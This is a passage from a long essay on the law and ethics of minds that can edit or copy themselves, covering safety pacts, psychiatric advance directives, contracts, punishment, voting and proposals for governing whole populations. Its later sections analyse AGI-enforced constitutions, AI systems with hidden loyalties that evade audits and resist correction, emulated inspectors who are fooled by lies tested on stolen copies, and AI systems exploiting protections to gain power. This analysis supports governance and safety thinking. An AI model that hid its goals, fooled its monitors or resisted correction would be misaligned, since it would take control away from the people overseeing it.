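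Beck is right that Parfit can't treat the husband as two people and the wife as one. But courts could avoid the puzzle by treating each of them as one person for life and still letting people make gifts they can't take back, as they already do with irrevocable trusts. If Ruth puts money in such a trust for her brother's children, she can't recover it by changing her mind, because she no longer owns it. A trust can't make her keep loving her brother, though. Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself* that people owe duties to themselves only in the present and can waive them. If so, Ruth can't oblige her later self to love him merely by promising herself that she will.

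Parfit is also concerned about what earlier selves do to later ones. A boy who starts smoking may hardly care about the man who will fall ill fifty years later. Parfit compares later selves to future generations, who have no vote and can't defend themselves. He thinks it is wrong to do to one's future self what it would be wrong to do to someone else, and that others should sometimes prevent it by force. He admits that people learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a choice is a mistake. If people could edit their minds, a government also couldn't rely on later selves to complain, since an edit can make them approve of it.

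### Safety pacts

Under one of the safety pacts Bostrom suggests, trusted friends could reverse an edit that the earlier self would have rejected. An emulation could also copy herself and appoint the copy as overseer. For a certain period, the copy could undo any changes it judged to be for the worse.

A copy of the earlier Ruth has an advantage over a friend because it doesn't have to guess what she valued. It can use her values to judge results she could not have known in advance. But a copy that spent a year supervising the changed Ruth would change as well, so it would be safer to pause it and wake it only for the review. Somebody would also have to decide what happened to the copy afterwards, and it might judge differently if it expected to be deleted.

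Suppose that ten of every hundred edits would have appalled the earlier self. An overseer recognises nine of those ten but also wrongly condemns nine of the other ninety. The overseer then reverses eighteen edits, half of them by mistake. If two overseers made their mistakes independently and both had to agree to a reversal, they would reverse about nine edits, eight of them correctly. Two copies of Ruth would probably make the same mistakes, so Ruth would do better to appoint one copy and her sister.

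The pact's main weakness is that the changed person may sincerely object. Suppose Ruth edits herself to worry less about money, with her sister as overseer. Six months later she has given up translation and works unpaid in a hospice. She says calmly that she has never been so sure of anything and does not want to go back. Her sister knows that the old Ruth, who was saving for her brother's children, would have been horrified. If her sister reverses the edit, she will be removing a lucid adult's convictions by force. If she doesn't, the pact has failed in the one case where Ruth needed it, because if Ruth had regretted the edit, she could have reversed it herself.

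Reversal is easier to defend soon after the change. After a week, the new Ruth has built very little on her new values, but after ten years she may have a husband who has only known her with them. A pact could therefore let the overseer reverse an edit freely during the first month, and after that only with Ruth's consent. If an effect took longer than a month to appear, the overseer would need her consent to undo the edit that caused it.

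A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Devil's Offers* suggests that a self-modification could undo itself automatically, as Windows restores the old screen resolution after a few seconds in case the user can't see the screen. But the edited Ruth would cancel the reset if she could. It would be safer for every trial to end after a week, whatever she said. The old Ruth, remembering the week, would then decide whether to have the edit again. The edited Ruth might object as the end approached, but she would have existed for only a few days and would have known the date from the start.

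### What psychiatry has tried

Some psychiatric patients already write self-binding directives, in which they consent in advance to hospital admission and treatment that they expect to refuse during a crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that patients cannot revoke a directive during the kind of crisis it covers.

Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of 932 people with the condition, of whom 77 percent were in favour and 10 percent against. Of the 463 supporters whose reasons they analysed, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. Supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained (36 percent compared with 25 percent), so inexperience of compulsory treatment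 doesn't explain the support. But only about 6 percent of the people who received the survey completed it, and they may have had unusually strong views.

Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said in some form that their judgement during illness was valid too. One described being happy and productive when manic, making important progress in life, and doing far more damage when depressed. This person is much like Ruth in the hospice, except that a psychiatrist would diagnose an illness.

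The Netherlands has had legislation on such directives since 2008, which it updated in 2020, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, describe its safeguards:

- Someone must check that the patient has the capacity to make the decision when she writes the directive.
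- The patient must specify what treatment she wants, when it should start and how long it may last.
- A judge must authorise any compulsory treatment, and a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case.
- To revoke the directive, the patient must meet the same conditions as when she made it.

England and Wales have chosen something weaker. Under the *Mental Health Act 2025*, people will be able to write "advance choice documents" setting out their decisions, wishes or feelings about future care. Clinicians will have to consider these documents and give a reason for not following one, according to NHS Providers. That part of the Act had not come into force by May 2026. The government will phase in the main changes over ten years, probably starting no earlier than 2027, according to Rethink Mental Illness's *The Mental Health Act 2025*.

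An advance choice document applies only if the person lacks capacity when the question arises. Ruth in the hospice understands her decision and can explain it, so the document would not apply to her. Gergel and colleagues mention proposals to enforce directives regardless of capacity, but call them the most controversial, and most of the patients they surveyed seemed to assume that impaired capacity was the justification. Psychiatry therefore offers good support for pacts against edits that leave someone confused or deluded, but very little for pacts against changes of value. Its closest precedent for the latter is the Dutch rule on revocation, which lets a clear-headed patient free herself only by repeating the procedure. Ruth's pact could similarly bind her only until an independent examiner confirmed that she knew what she was giving up.

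The best recent trial tested ordinary advance directives, without the self-binding part. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, studied 394 French adults with severe mental illness whom doctors had admitted to hospital against their will within the past year. Peer workers, who had been through mental illness themselves, offered half of them help with writing a directive. Over the next year, 27 percent of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 percent of the others. The shares with any admission were much closer, at 36 and 40 percent, so the programme seems mainly to have made more people go in willingly. Only 29 people used their directive in a crisis, which suggests that planning and talking helped as much as the document. Likewise, the most useful part of a safety pact for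 Ruth might be having to tell her sister, before the edit, what would count as it going wrong.

### Debts and other bargains

Suppose Ruth borrows £20,000 for an edit that makes her fluent in Finnish, then edits away her interest in money and her embarrassment at owing it. Most of contract law would still work, because a court can take her savings however she feels about the debt. Lenders have always dealt with people who lose the will to repay. A lender that was relying on her future work has a harder problem, because a court can't seize wages she no longer cares to earn.

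Lenders would charge more interest. Suppose a lender needs a 3 percent return on one-year loans and recovers a fifth of what it lent to borrowers who edit away their motive to repay. If 5 percent of borrowers do this, it has to charge about 7.4 percent. If 20 percent do, it has to charge nearly 24 percent. A rate that high would discourage people who meant to repay but not those who planned to edit themselves, so the share of borrowers who don't repay would probably rise further.

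Collateral would help a great deal. If the lender could recover 90 percent from each defaulter by selling what they had pledged, it could charge about 6 percent even if a fifth of borrowers defaulted. But people with nothing to pledge would struggle to borrow, and they may be the ones who most need the Finnish.

Ruth could instead agree to tell the lender before making any edit that would affect her willingness to work or repay, and the lender could then demand early repayment. An auditor could tell the lender only that she planned such an edit, and not mention her grief.

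A stricter contract would forbid such edits until Ruth had repaid the loan. Banks already stop companies that owe them money from selling a factory or borrowing more. A five-year ban on deleting one motive seems tolerable, but a thirty-year mortgage that required her to stay ambitious would let a bank decide what sort of person she was for most of her adult life. Her landlord and her employer would soon want similar clauses.

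In 1852, the singer Johanna Wagner broke a contract with one theatre to appear at another. An English court forbade her to sing at the second theatre but would not order her to sing at the first. Judges could similarly make Ruth pay for the loss her edit caused without ordering her to keep or restore a motive. They would have to limit the payment, because a large enough penalty would have the same effect as an order.

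Some promises are harder to protect because the motive is part of what the other person needs. If Ruth agrees to bring up her brother's children and then deletes her love for them, a court can make her provide for them but can't make her love them, and no collateral would make up for the loss. Parents sometimes stop loving their children now, but hardly ever deliberately and within hours. A court could require people to sign a safety pact before becoming guardians. Ruth's sister would then have a much stronger claim to reverse the edit than in the hospice case, because she would be protecting children who relied on Ruth as she was before.

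Emulations would cause further trouble for contract law. An emulation could borrow money, copy herself, give the money to the copy and leave the original bankrupt. Making every later copy liable for the whole debt would prevent this. Speed would be a more awkward problem. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* raises the question of how courts would cope with legal persons who might think about ten million times as fast as people do. To such a mind, thirty days' notice would last about 820,000 years. If the contract counted the fast mind's own days instead, the notice would expire in about a quarter of a second of ordinary time.

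### Punishment after a change

Governments punish people partly to deter crime, but someone planning a fraud could delete her fear of prison first. English judges already refuse to excuse a man who decides to kill and then gets drunk to find the courage. They could treat the deletion the same way, and a record of it would help prove that she had planned the crime.

The case is harder when a person edits away her conscience for some other reason, such as unbearable guilt, and later attacks someone on impulse, because she didn't plan the attack. She resembles a driver who has a seizure at the wheel after ignoring a doctor's warning not to drive. A court could hold her responsible for the risk she took when she made the edit, provided someone had warned her about it.

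Prison might become a much weaker punishment. An inmate who could set her mood to contentment might serve ten years happily, and an emulation could pause herself and wake on the day of her release. The government could forbid this, but guards would then be keeping people miserable who could easily relieve their own misery. A prisoner would still lose time with her friends and her work, so prison would still deter people who judged the future by what they care about now. Fines would deter anyone who still wanted things that money buys.

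Punishment can be meant to give people what they deserve as well as to deter, and Parfit argues that changes in a person can reduce what she deserves. He imagines a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thinks this man may no longer deserve punishment. He compares a criminal's later self to a sane accomplice, who deserves less punishment if he had less to do with the crime.

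If people could change quickly, this principle would give criminals a loophole. Say Ruth would gain 3 from a fraud and lose 10 if she went to prison, and she has a 50 percent chance of conviction. The expected punishment is 5, so she stays honest. If she could halve her sentence by editing her character before the trial, the expected punishment would be 2.5, and she would expect to gain from the fraud.

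Under Parfit's principle, however, an edit that removed Ruth's greed would only slightly reduce the punishment she deserved, because it would leave her memories, plans and most of her character in place. Parfit also says that most accounts of desert would consider the nature and cause of the change. His example is the pleasure-seeking young Italian who became St Francis, whose conversion was not an attempt to reduce a punishment. A court could reasonably ignore any edit made after a crime when deciding what the offender deserved.

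Remorse would become much less useful to judges. They often give shorter sentences to people who are truly sorry, but an offender could install real remorse the night before her hearing and delete it the following week. To keep rewarding remorse, judges would have to know how long it would last.

An edit would matter far more to rehabilitation. Parfit notes that the case for reforming or detaining someone to prevent further crimes depends on what they are like now. Suppose a man attacks his wife out of jealousy and removes the jealousy the day after his arrest. If experts can confirm that it is gone and that he can't restore it, nobody needs to lock him up to reform him or to protect her. His wife might still be outraged if he walked free that week, because she thinks he deserves punishment, and the government might also want to deter other jealous husbands.

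Copying, like changing, makes it harder to decide whom to punish. Parfit asks whether, if he split into two people, both would deserve punishment for his earlier crimes, and concludes that philosophers can defend either answer. If an emulation committed a fraud, split into ten and faced five years in prison, jailing one copy at random would give each an expected sentence of only six months. Jailing all ten for five years each would mean fifty years of prison for one fraud. Jailing all ten seems more reasonable, because every copy remembers planning the fraud and offenders could otherwise easily dilute their punishment by copying themselves. A copy made before anyone planned the fraud would be innocent.

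### An edit in place of prison

A government might offer convicted people a choice between prison and an edit to their minds. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for having sex with a man, and he accepted hormone treatment instead of prison. Few people now think his consent made the treatment acceptable.

Philosophers often test whether an offer is coercive by asking what would have happened without it. If the normal sentence for an assault is five years, and the court adds the option of an edit, the offender has lost nothing by being asked. But if judges start giving ten years to those who refuse, the offer has become a threat. This could happen gradually, because once most offenders accept, judges might see refusal as a sign that an offender is dangerous.

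Turing's case shows that a fair baseline isn't enough. The prison sentence he faced was unjust, because what he did should not have been a crime. A later government can release a prisoner and apologise, but a man whose desires have been changed may no longer think he was wronged. If a protester breaks the law out of conviction, editing the trait behind the crime may mean editing her conscience. Courts could reduce the danger by offering only reversible edits that weaken an impulse the offender already wants to lose, such as a violent temper, and by never offering edits to political or religious beliefs. They could also have one judge set the prison sentence before anyone mentions the edit.

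### Voters who change their convictions

When employers and landlords could watch how people voted, they could buy votes. The secret ballot stopped much of this, because a man who had taken a bribe could vote as he liked without anyone knowing. It would not protect a voter who had edited her convictions. If Ruth's employer paid her to make herself a sincere supporter of his party, she would vote for it even in private.

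In a close election, this might not cost much. If ten million people vote and the result is 51 percent to 49, changing 100,001 minds reverses it. At £100 each, this would cost about £10 million.

Legislators could extend bribery laws to make it a crime to demand or pay for an edit to someone's political beliefs. Prosecutors could enforce this against an employer who put the demand in writing. Enforcement would be much harder if the employer paid for an edit meant to make employees calmer or more ambitious, and it also happened to change how they voted.

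Sometimes nobody would be to blame. If everyone in Ruth's town supported one party, she might edit her opinions so that people would invite her to dinner. People already drift towards their neighbours' views, and officials don't check whether voters formed their opinions honestly. An official with the power to disqualify insincere voters would be more dangerous than the edits. But opinions Ruth picked up gradually from her neighbours might fade if she moved away, whereas an irreversible edit would last for every later election. A ban on permanent edits to political beliefs would at least let people change their minds again.

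Elected representatives could reasonably face stricter rules. Voters may accept a politician changing her position after hearing new evidence, but they would have good reason to object if she deleted the conviction that won her the seat. The rules could require her to disclose any edit she makes to her values while in office, and a significant edit could trigger a new election.

### Votes for copies

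Copying is a more direct threat to elections. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and one of them, an emulation, makes 10,000 copies of herself. If every copy gets a vote, she and her copies have 10,001 of the 20,000 votes, which is a majority. If their number doubled every day, starting with her alone, they would have a majority in two weeks.

Large families and new arrivals have always changed electorates, but slowly, and children often disagree with their parents. New copies would agree with each other about almost everything, and their creator could choose them for that reason. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* warns that AI systems could exploit badly designed protections for digital minds to gain power, and a vote for every copy would be an obvious target. The town has several alternatives:

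| Rule | Votes for the emulation and her copies at first | Votes after 18 years, if numbers stay the same | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 10,001 of 20,000 | 10,001 of 20,000 | One person can take over the town |
| Copies share the original's vote | 1 of 10,000 | 1 of 10,000 | Copies who have lived apart for years have almost no say |
| Copies wait 18 years for a vote | 1 of 10,000 | 10,001 of 20,000 | A patient person can still take over |

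Having a person's copies share one vote seems fair on the first day, when they are nearly identical. It becomes unfair as they form their own friendships and careers and begin to disagree, because they would live under laws on wages, housing and perhaps deletion that they had almost no power to change.

The town could use Parfit's idea of degrees and give each copy a larger share of a vote as it became less like the others. But officials would have to read minds to measure the differences. The emulation could also cheat by giving her copies different hobbies and memories without changing their politics.

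A simpler rule would have copies share their original's vote at first and apply for full votes after some years, with a limit on how many the town granted each year. Many countries have a somewhat similar rule for immigrants, who must live there for several years before they can become citizens and vote. The limit would prevent a sudden takeover and give the other residents time to get to know the copies, but the residents who set it would have an interest in keeping it low.

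## Proposals for controlling the direction of a whole population

A limit on new votes would protect a town's elections from an emulation with 10,000 copies, but it wouldn't affect which kinds of mind became common. If copies that never rested earned more than the others, they could pay for more copies of themselves and would spread anyway. Some writers want governments to influence which kinds of mind spread. Their proposals range from a tax that one country could introduce alone to an authority that nobody could escape.

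### Taxing one kind of mind to support another

Laws and customs already affect who prospers, and a type of agent that spreads quickly under one tax code may become less common under another. Bostrom therefore thinks it would be misleading to describe support for eudaemonic agents as helping the weak. He would rather tax outsourcing than ban it, because people would then still use efficient modules for the jobs where they save the most.

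Suppose a country has two equally large groups. Members of one have given up leisure and earn 10 units each, while members of the other have kept their weekends and earn 9. Each group grows by 1 percent a year for every unit of income each member has after taxes and transfers, so without a tax the workers grow by 10 percent and the weekenders by 9. A 10 percent tax on the workers leaves them with 9 units each, so the two groups grow equally fast. If the government gives the revenue to the weekenders, a 5 percent tax is enough, because moving 0.5 units from each worker to each weekender leaves everyone with 9.5.

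The tax rate that equalises incomes depends on the workers' share of the population, s, and equals 10 percent × (1 − s). It is 9 percent when one person in ten is a worker but only 1 percent when nine in ten are, because many people then pay and few need support. A government that started late could therefore set a lower tax, but the tax only holds the shares where they are, so if the government waited until weekenders were a tenth of the population, they would stay at a tenth.

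If one weekender in a thousand also edits away the love of idleness each year, the weekenders have to grow slightly faster than the workers to make up for the loss. With two equal groups, the 5 percent tax would have to rise to 6 percent.

Bostrom worries about types that would leave eudaemonic agents with fewer resources in total, but he doesn't want to tax every type that lacks eudaemonic traits. Many types without those traits would be harmless, and some would be useful, such as robots that own property and add to the economy but feel nothing. If eudaemonic agents hold half of 100 units of resources, and robots raise the total to 1,000 but reduce the agents' share to a tenth, the agents go from 50 units to 100.

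The government would also have to define who qualified for the subsidy. If it paid people to dance, some would dance only for the minimum time required. People who could edit their minds might keep dancing but remove their enjoyment of it, and a tax inspector would see no difference. The list of worthwhile activities would probably reflect the tastes of whoever wrote it. Officials might subsidise opera but leave out activities invented a century later.

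### Why one country would lose ground

At first, the 5 percent tax costs the country as a whole nothing, because it only moves money from one citizen to another. But suppose a neighbouring country starts with the same two groups and no tax. Both populations initially grow by 9.5 percent a year. The neighbour's workers then gradually outnumber its weekenders, and its growth rises towards 10 percent while the taxing country's stays at 9.5 percent.

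After about 290 years, the neighbour has twice as many people as the other society, and its own population has doubled only about 39 times. If populations of emulations doubled every two weeks, this would take a year and a half.

Migration could make it happen sooner. A worker who moved abroad would keep 10 instead of 9.5, and each one who left would reduce the money available for the weekenders. The government could forbid workers to leave, but that would violate the right to leave, which Nozick's communities depend on.

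Countries could remove the temptation to undercut one another by agreeing on a common tax. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinational companies, so that no country could attract them by charging less. In 2025, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from much of it. A tax on kinds of mind would face the same pressure from any country powerful enough to demand an exception. It would also be easier to evade, because a company has offices and accounts, while a lineage of emulations might run on undeclared computers.

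### Inspectors who forget

Checking such an agreement would require each country to let foreign inspectors look inside its computers. The inspectors would see military secrets as well as any undeclared emulations, and after a few years they might take bribes or come to sympathise with the people they were watching. Shulman suggests using emulated inspectors who regularly forget everything they have seen.

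He imagines two countries that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different superorganism. Copies from both lineages form a joint team, which runs inside a program that anyone can read and that protects its members from tampering. Every member can examine the same evidence and has her own way of alerting the outside world, but messages must be public and too short to hide a code. The team is regularly restored to a saved state, so its members cannot carry secrets home and their values have no time to drift.

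A country could use the same method to supply its police. Shulman thinks there might be one such copy for each of the other residents, which would allow "incredibly detailed observation and regulation". These police could enforce limits on copying or dangerous experiments with minds. They could equally protect a liberal constitution or, as he warns, a permanent totalitarian government. Ruth might mind being watched all day less if the copy forgot what it saw by midnight, but she would still be under surveillance.

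Forgetting also makes it harder for the inspectors to notice gradual changes. If a country adds one hidden computer a day, each day's team finds almost exactly what the previous day's team found and can't remember last year to compare. A written log would help, but its entries might mislead each new team, as notes from earlier tasks have misled AI agents. Recording only numbers, such as each site's electricity use, would make the log harder to abuse, but it would miss anything those numbers don't measure.

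A country might also steal a copy of its rival's inspector, test many lies on it until one worked, and then tell that lie to every inspector on duty. The same lie could keep working because these inspectors would return to their saved state each time, whereas ordinary inspectors might learn from being fooled. The countries would have to guard the saved copies very closely, replace them often, and test each replacement.

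Shulman thinks countries could extend these methods to many superorganisms and eventually form a singleton. Hanson doubts that unity would extend that far. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that even people with identical values can coordinate badly, and that evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than organisations are now.

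His doubts matter less for the inspectors than for the singleton. An inspector does a narrow job for a short time, so it matters little if she is slow to invent things. The two lineages on a team only have to distrust each other enough to report cheating, so they don't need to share values. A world order made of thousands of superorganisms would need them to agree on much more. Shulman's best answer is that they would have a strong reason to try to agree, because each would otherwise have to risk dangerous changes to its own members to avoid falling behind.

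### A constitution that enforces itself

Shulman also helped develop a proposal that doesn't depend on copies of people. In *AGI and Lock-in*, he, Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve an institution's goals for an extremely long time. MacAskill summarises the method in his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence. He assumes that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. This dominant power would give an AGI the constitution as its goal, store copies of the AGI's weights in many places, and check later versions against the original. It would also have to keep the AGI in power. The AGI might run the country, or every military and police machine might obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. These machines would also watch for anyone building forces loyal to something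 else.

Storage is probably the easiest step. Suppose each of ten copies has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in any year, and lost copies are replaced from the survivors every January. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is one in 10²⁰. A war or a shared software fault could destroy them together, but the owners could reduce that risk by storing the copies on different machines in distant places.

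Checking against the original AGI is harder. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the American constitution means. But Madison's ghost would know nothing about emulations. Before he could decide whether ten copies of Ruth were one citizen or ten, someone would have to teach him several centuries of history, and learning it might change his opinions. Similarly, the original AGI may not understand a new case without learning more, and that learning may make it a less reliable record of the original goal.

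The AGI could also be given the wrong goal without anyone noticing. *Here Are The Pathways* lists secret loyalties among the ways AI could help a small group take power, and describes a proposal to audit AI systems for hidden objectives. If an engineer gave the constitutional AGI a hidden loyalty to himself, all ten stored copies would have it. Later checks would miss the loyalty because they would compare the working version with a corrupted original. Auditors would have to find it before the AGI gained control of the army, since the AGI might prevent anyone from correcting it afterwards.

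A country could use this method without dominating the world. Two countries could also use it to enforce a treaty, provided each could verify that all the other's military and police machines obeyed the treaty. MacAskill thinks such verification would be possible in principle if people learned to read an AGI's goals from its weights. Both sides might want a treaty to avoid a war or an economic conflict, and he adds that it need not last forever. Such a treaty could set the common tax and remove much of the temptation to cheat.

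People in power would also have a reason to make their values permanent. MacAskill points out that leaving values open to change can look reckless, because a fascist government might take over later. A fascist could use the same argument against leaving open the possibility of democracy. The argument therefore applies to everyone in power, whether or not their values are good.

A constitution could include a procedure for amending it, which the AGI would also enforce. But in a society of self-modifiers, someone who wanted an amendment could try to edit the voters' minds. The constitution would have to forbid compulsory edits to political beliefs and give people time to reconsider before a vote took effect. Making amendments very difficult instead would guard against majorities manufactured this way, but it would also make the founders' mistakes hard to correct.

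### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Bostrom thinks that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, could control selection permanently, because a treaty between two countries doesn't bind a third. With no outside competitors, a singleton could indefinitely support dancers and others whose activities give them no competitive advantage. It would also have to stop its own members from evolving into something that overthrew it, perhaps by taxing different types separately and banning the most dangerous ones.

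Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, requires a singleton to be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to effectively control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

Bostrom would count a world government or a dominant AI as a singleton. He would also count an emulation that had made itself superintelligent and taken over the world, or separate cultures that had no common government but all held the same basic values. A moral code could become a singleton too if its followers favoured each other and could enforce it.

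The moral code would spread through self-interest. If following it costs Ruth 10 percent of her income, and clients who follow it pay other followers 20 percent more, she gains by joining once those clients provide over half of her income. But a superorganism that trades mainly with itself would have no such reason to join, and it is one of the competitors that people most need to restrain.

Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that his claim is partly true by definition. If every power joined a treaty that controlled selection, he could call the treaty a singleton. His more substantial claim, that anything less would fail, depends on how easily countries can defend themselves. A singleton is necessary only if slower powers can't protect themselves, or if people care about what happens outside their own borders.

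### How little it could do

A singleton might interfere very little in people's lives. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and a few other background conditions, and that the people living under it hardly notice. It could even encourage variety among them, and it would not have to ban experiments because it could step in later if one turned out badly.

If minds copied themselves quickly, a singleton that waited to intervene might act too late. Suppose a dangerous type starts as one in a million and grows by 10 percent a day relative to everyone else. It reaches 1 percent of the population after about 97 days and half after about 145. A singleton that checked once a year could easily find the type already in the majority. To intervene in time, it might have to check every few weeks, including inside private computers. It would have to know a great deal about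 most people, even though it could still leave them alone.

Distance would make enforcement harder still, because colonists might change their minds thousands of years before any police could arrive. Bostrom proposes sending out only colonists who have a fundamental desire to obey the basic laws and to create only descendants who share that desire. The checks on new colonists would become stricter as technology improved. The singleton could also delay settling space until it knew how to ensure that colonists had this desire.

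The checks would have to improve quickly, however, so that each colony's chance of breaking away falls faster than the number of colonies rises. If each of a million colonies has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. With a billion colonies and the same checks, about a thousand would break away. This plan also requires someone to edit a permanent loyalty into every colonist. Liberals who want to protect people's ability to leave a community would object to that more than to almost anything else a government might do.

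### When nobody is left outside

If a singleton became tyrannical, nobody would be left to oppose it from outside. Bostrom admits that a singleton concentrates risk in this way, because it would lack the outside pressures that now limit the damage a bad state can do. Other states may overtake or invade a bad state, its people may emigrate, and new ideas and inventions may reach it from abroad. Its citizens may also see that people elsewhere live better and demand reform.

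If each country has a 1 percent chance of falling into tyranny in any year, and each tyranny has a 4 percent chance of ending, about a fifth of countries will be tyrannies in the long run. Suppose a singleton is ten times safer, with a 0.1 percent chance of falling each year, but can never recover. The chance that the whole world is a tyranny then passes a fifth after about 220 years and a half after about 690. These rates are invented, but if recovery is impossible, any constant yearly risk will eventually push the singleton's chance of being a tyranny above the share of separate countries that would be tyrannies. To avoid this, a singleton would have to make its risk fall towards zero or keep some way of recovering.

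In a 2008 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quoted his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He acknowledged that this involved a lot of guesswork, and warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could easily help to create this greater threat. His figure covers every cause of such a government, so it doesn't show how much a deliberate attempt to build a singleton would add to the risk.

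Mind editing would make a permanent tyranny easier to maintain. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies. He would not have had to die, and no soldier or police officer would have disagreed with him. MacAskill also thinks that people ruthless enough to become world dictators are more likely than others to be cruel, and that a dictator who never had to answer an opponent's arguments would be less likely to improve.

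Even a democratic singleton would remove one of the usual protections against bad government. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people could not "vote with their feet" against its policies, and that voters would know even less about what it did than they know about their national governments. If the singleton kept its communities separate, Ruth could still move from a town that subsidised opera to one that didn't, but she could not move away from the rules that applied to every community.

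Stagnation is a less dramatic danger and may be harder to notice. A singleton that chose the second-best way of organising an economy might never discover the best one, because no neighbour would have tried it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies inside it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson disagrees with MacAskill about lock-in but endorses his call for more experiments with policies and institutions. But a singleton would learn very little from such experiments if it shut down every one that outperformed its own policies.

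### Who edits the guards

Rulers have always depended on people who might refuse an order. If guards' minds can be edited, the danger comes from whoever controls the saved copy they are made from. Resetting the guards to that copy prevents gradual drift, but it would also spread any change in the copy to every officer. Someone who secretly altered it could take over a police force of billions by the next morning's reset.

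Several custodians could share control of the copy. Suppose there are seven, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of supporting a corrupt change. Such a change would pass about one time in 370 if four votes are required, and about one time in 5,700 if five are required.

But people will sometimes need to correct the guards. If each custodian also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly opposing a good correction, the correction would fail about one time in 370 under the four-vote rule and one time in 39 under the five-vote rule. So a rule that protects better against a coup also makes mistakes harder to fix. These figures assume that the custodians err independently. But their minds would be editable too, and if an employer or lover persuaded several of them to accept the same edit, they would tend to make the same errors. It would help if they could not edit their values while in office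 and lived under different governments, though different governments would not exist under a singleton.

### Which measures people could take back

| Proposal | What it could prevent | Main risk | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and subsidies in one country | Eudaemonic agents losing ground at home | Rivals outgrow the country | Yes, by changing the law |
| Joint inspection by copies | Secret breaches of a treaty | One trick fools every inspector, or a ruler uses the same methods at home | Yes, while each side can withdraw |
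| A constitution or treaty enforced by AI | Coups and the slow weakening of agreed rules | A mistake or hidden loyalty in the original becomes permanent | Only if its rules allow changes or an end date, and the AI follows them |
| A singleton | Competition between powers, including arms races and a race for space | Tyranny or stagnation with nobody outside to end it | Perhaps never |

The measures that are easiest to undo are also the easiest for rivals to defeat, which is a reason to combine them. Countries could agree on a common tax, use joint teams to check it, and let AI systems enforce the agreement for twenty years at a time. Each renewal would let people correct what had gone wrong, but they might also fail to renew. If the chance of that is 5 percent each time, the agreement has about a 63 percent chance of lasting through nine renewals, or two centuries.

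A lapse in the agreement would matter more the faster minds could multiply. If the population doubled about every seven years, as in the example of the two countries, governments could spend decades negotiating a new agreement before a neighbour without the tax gained much, but they would have only a few months if it doubled every two weeks. They could therefore start each negotiation five years before the old agreement expires, and keep the limits on copying in force until they had either signed a new agreement or openly voted to do without one.
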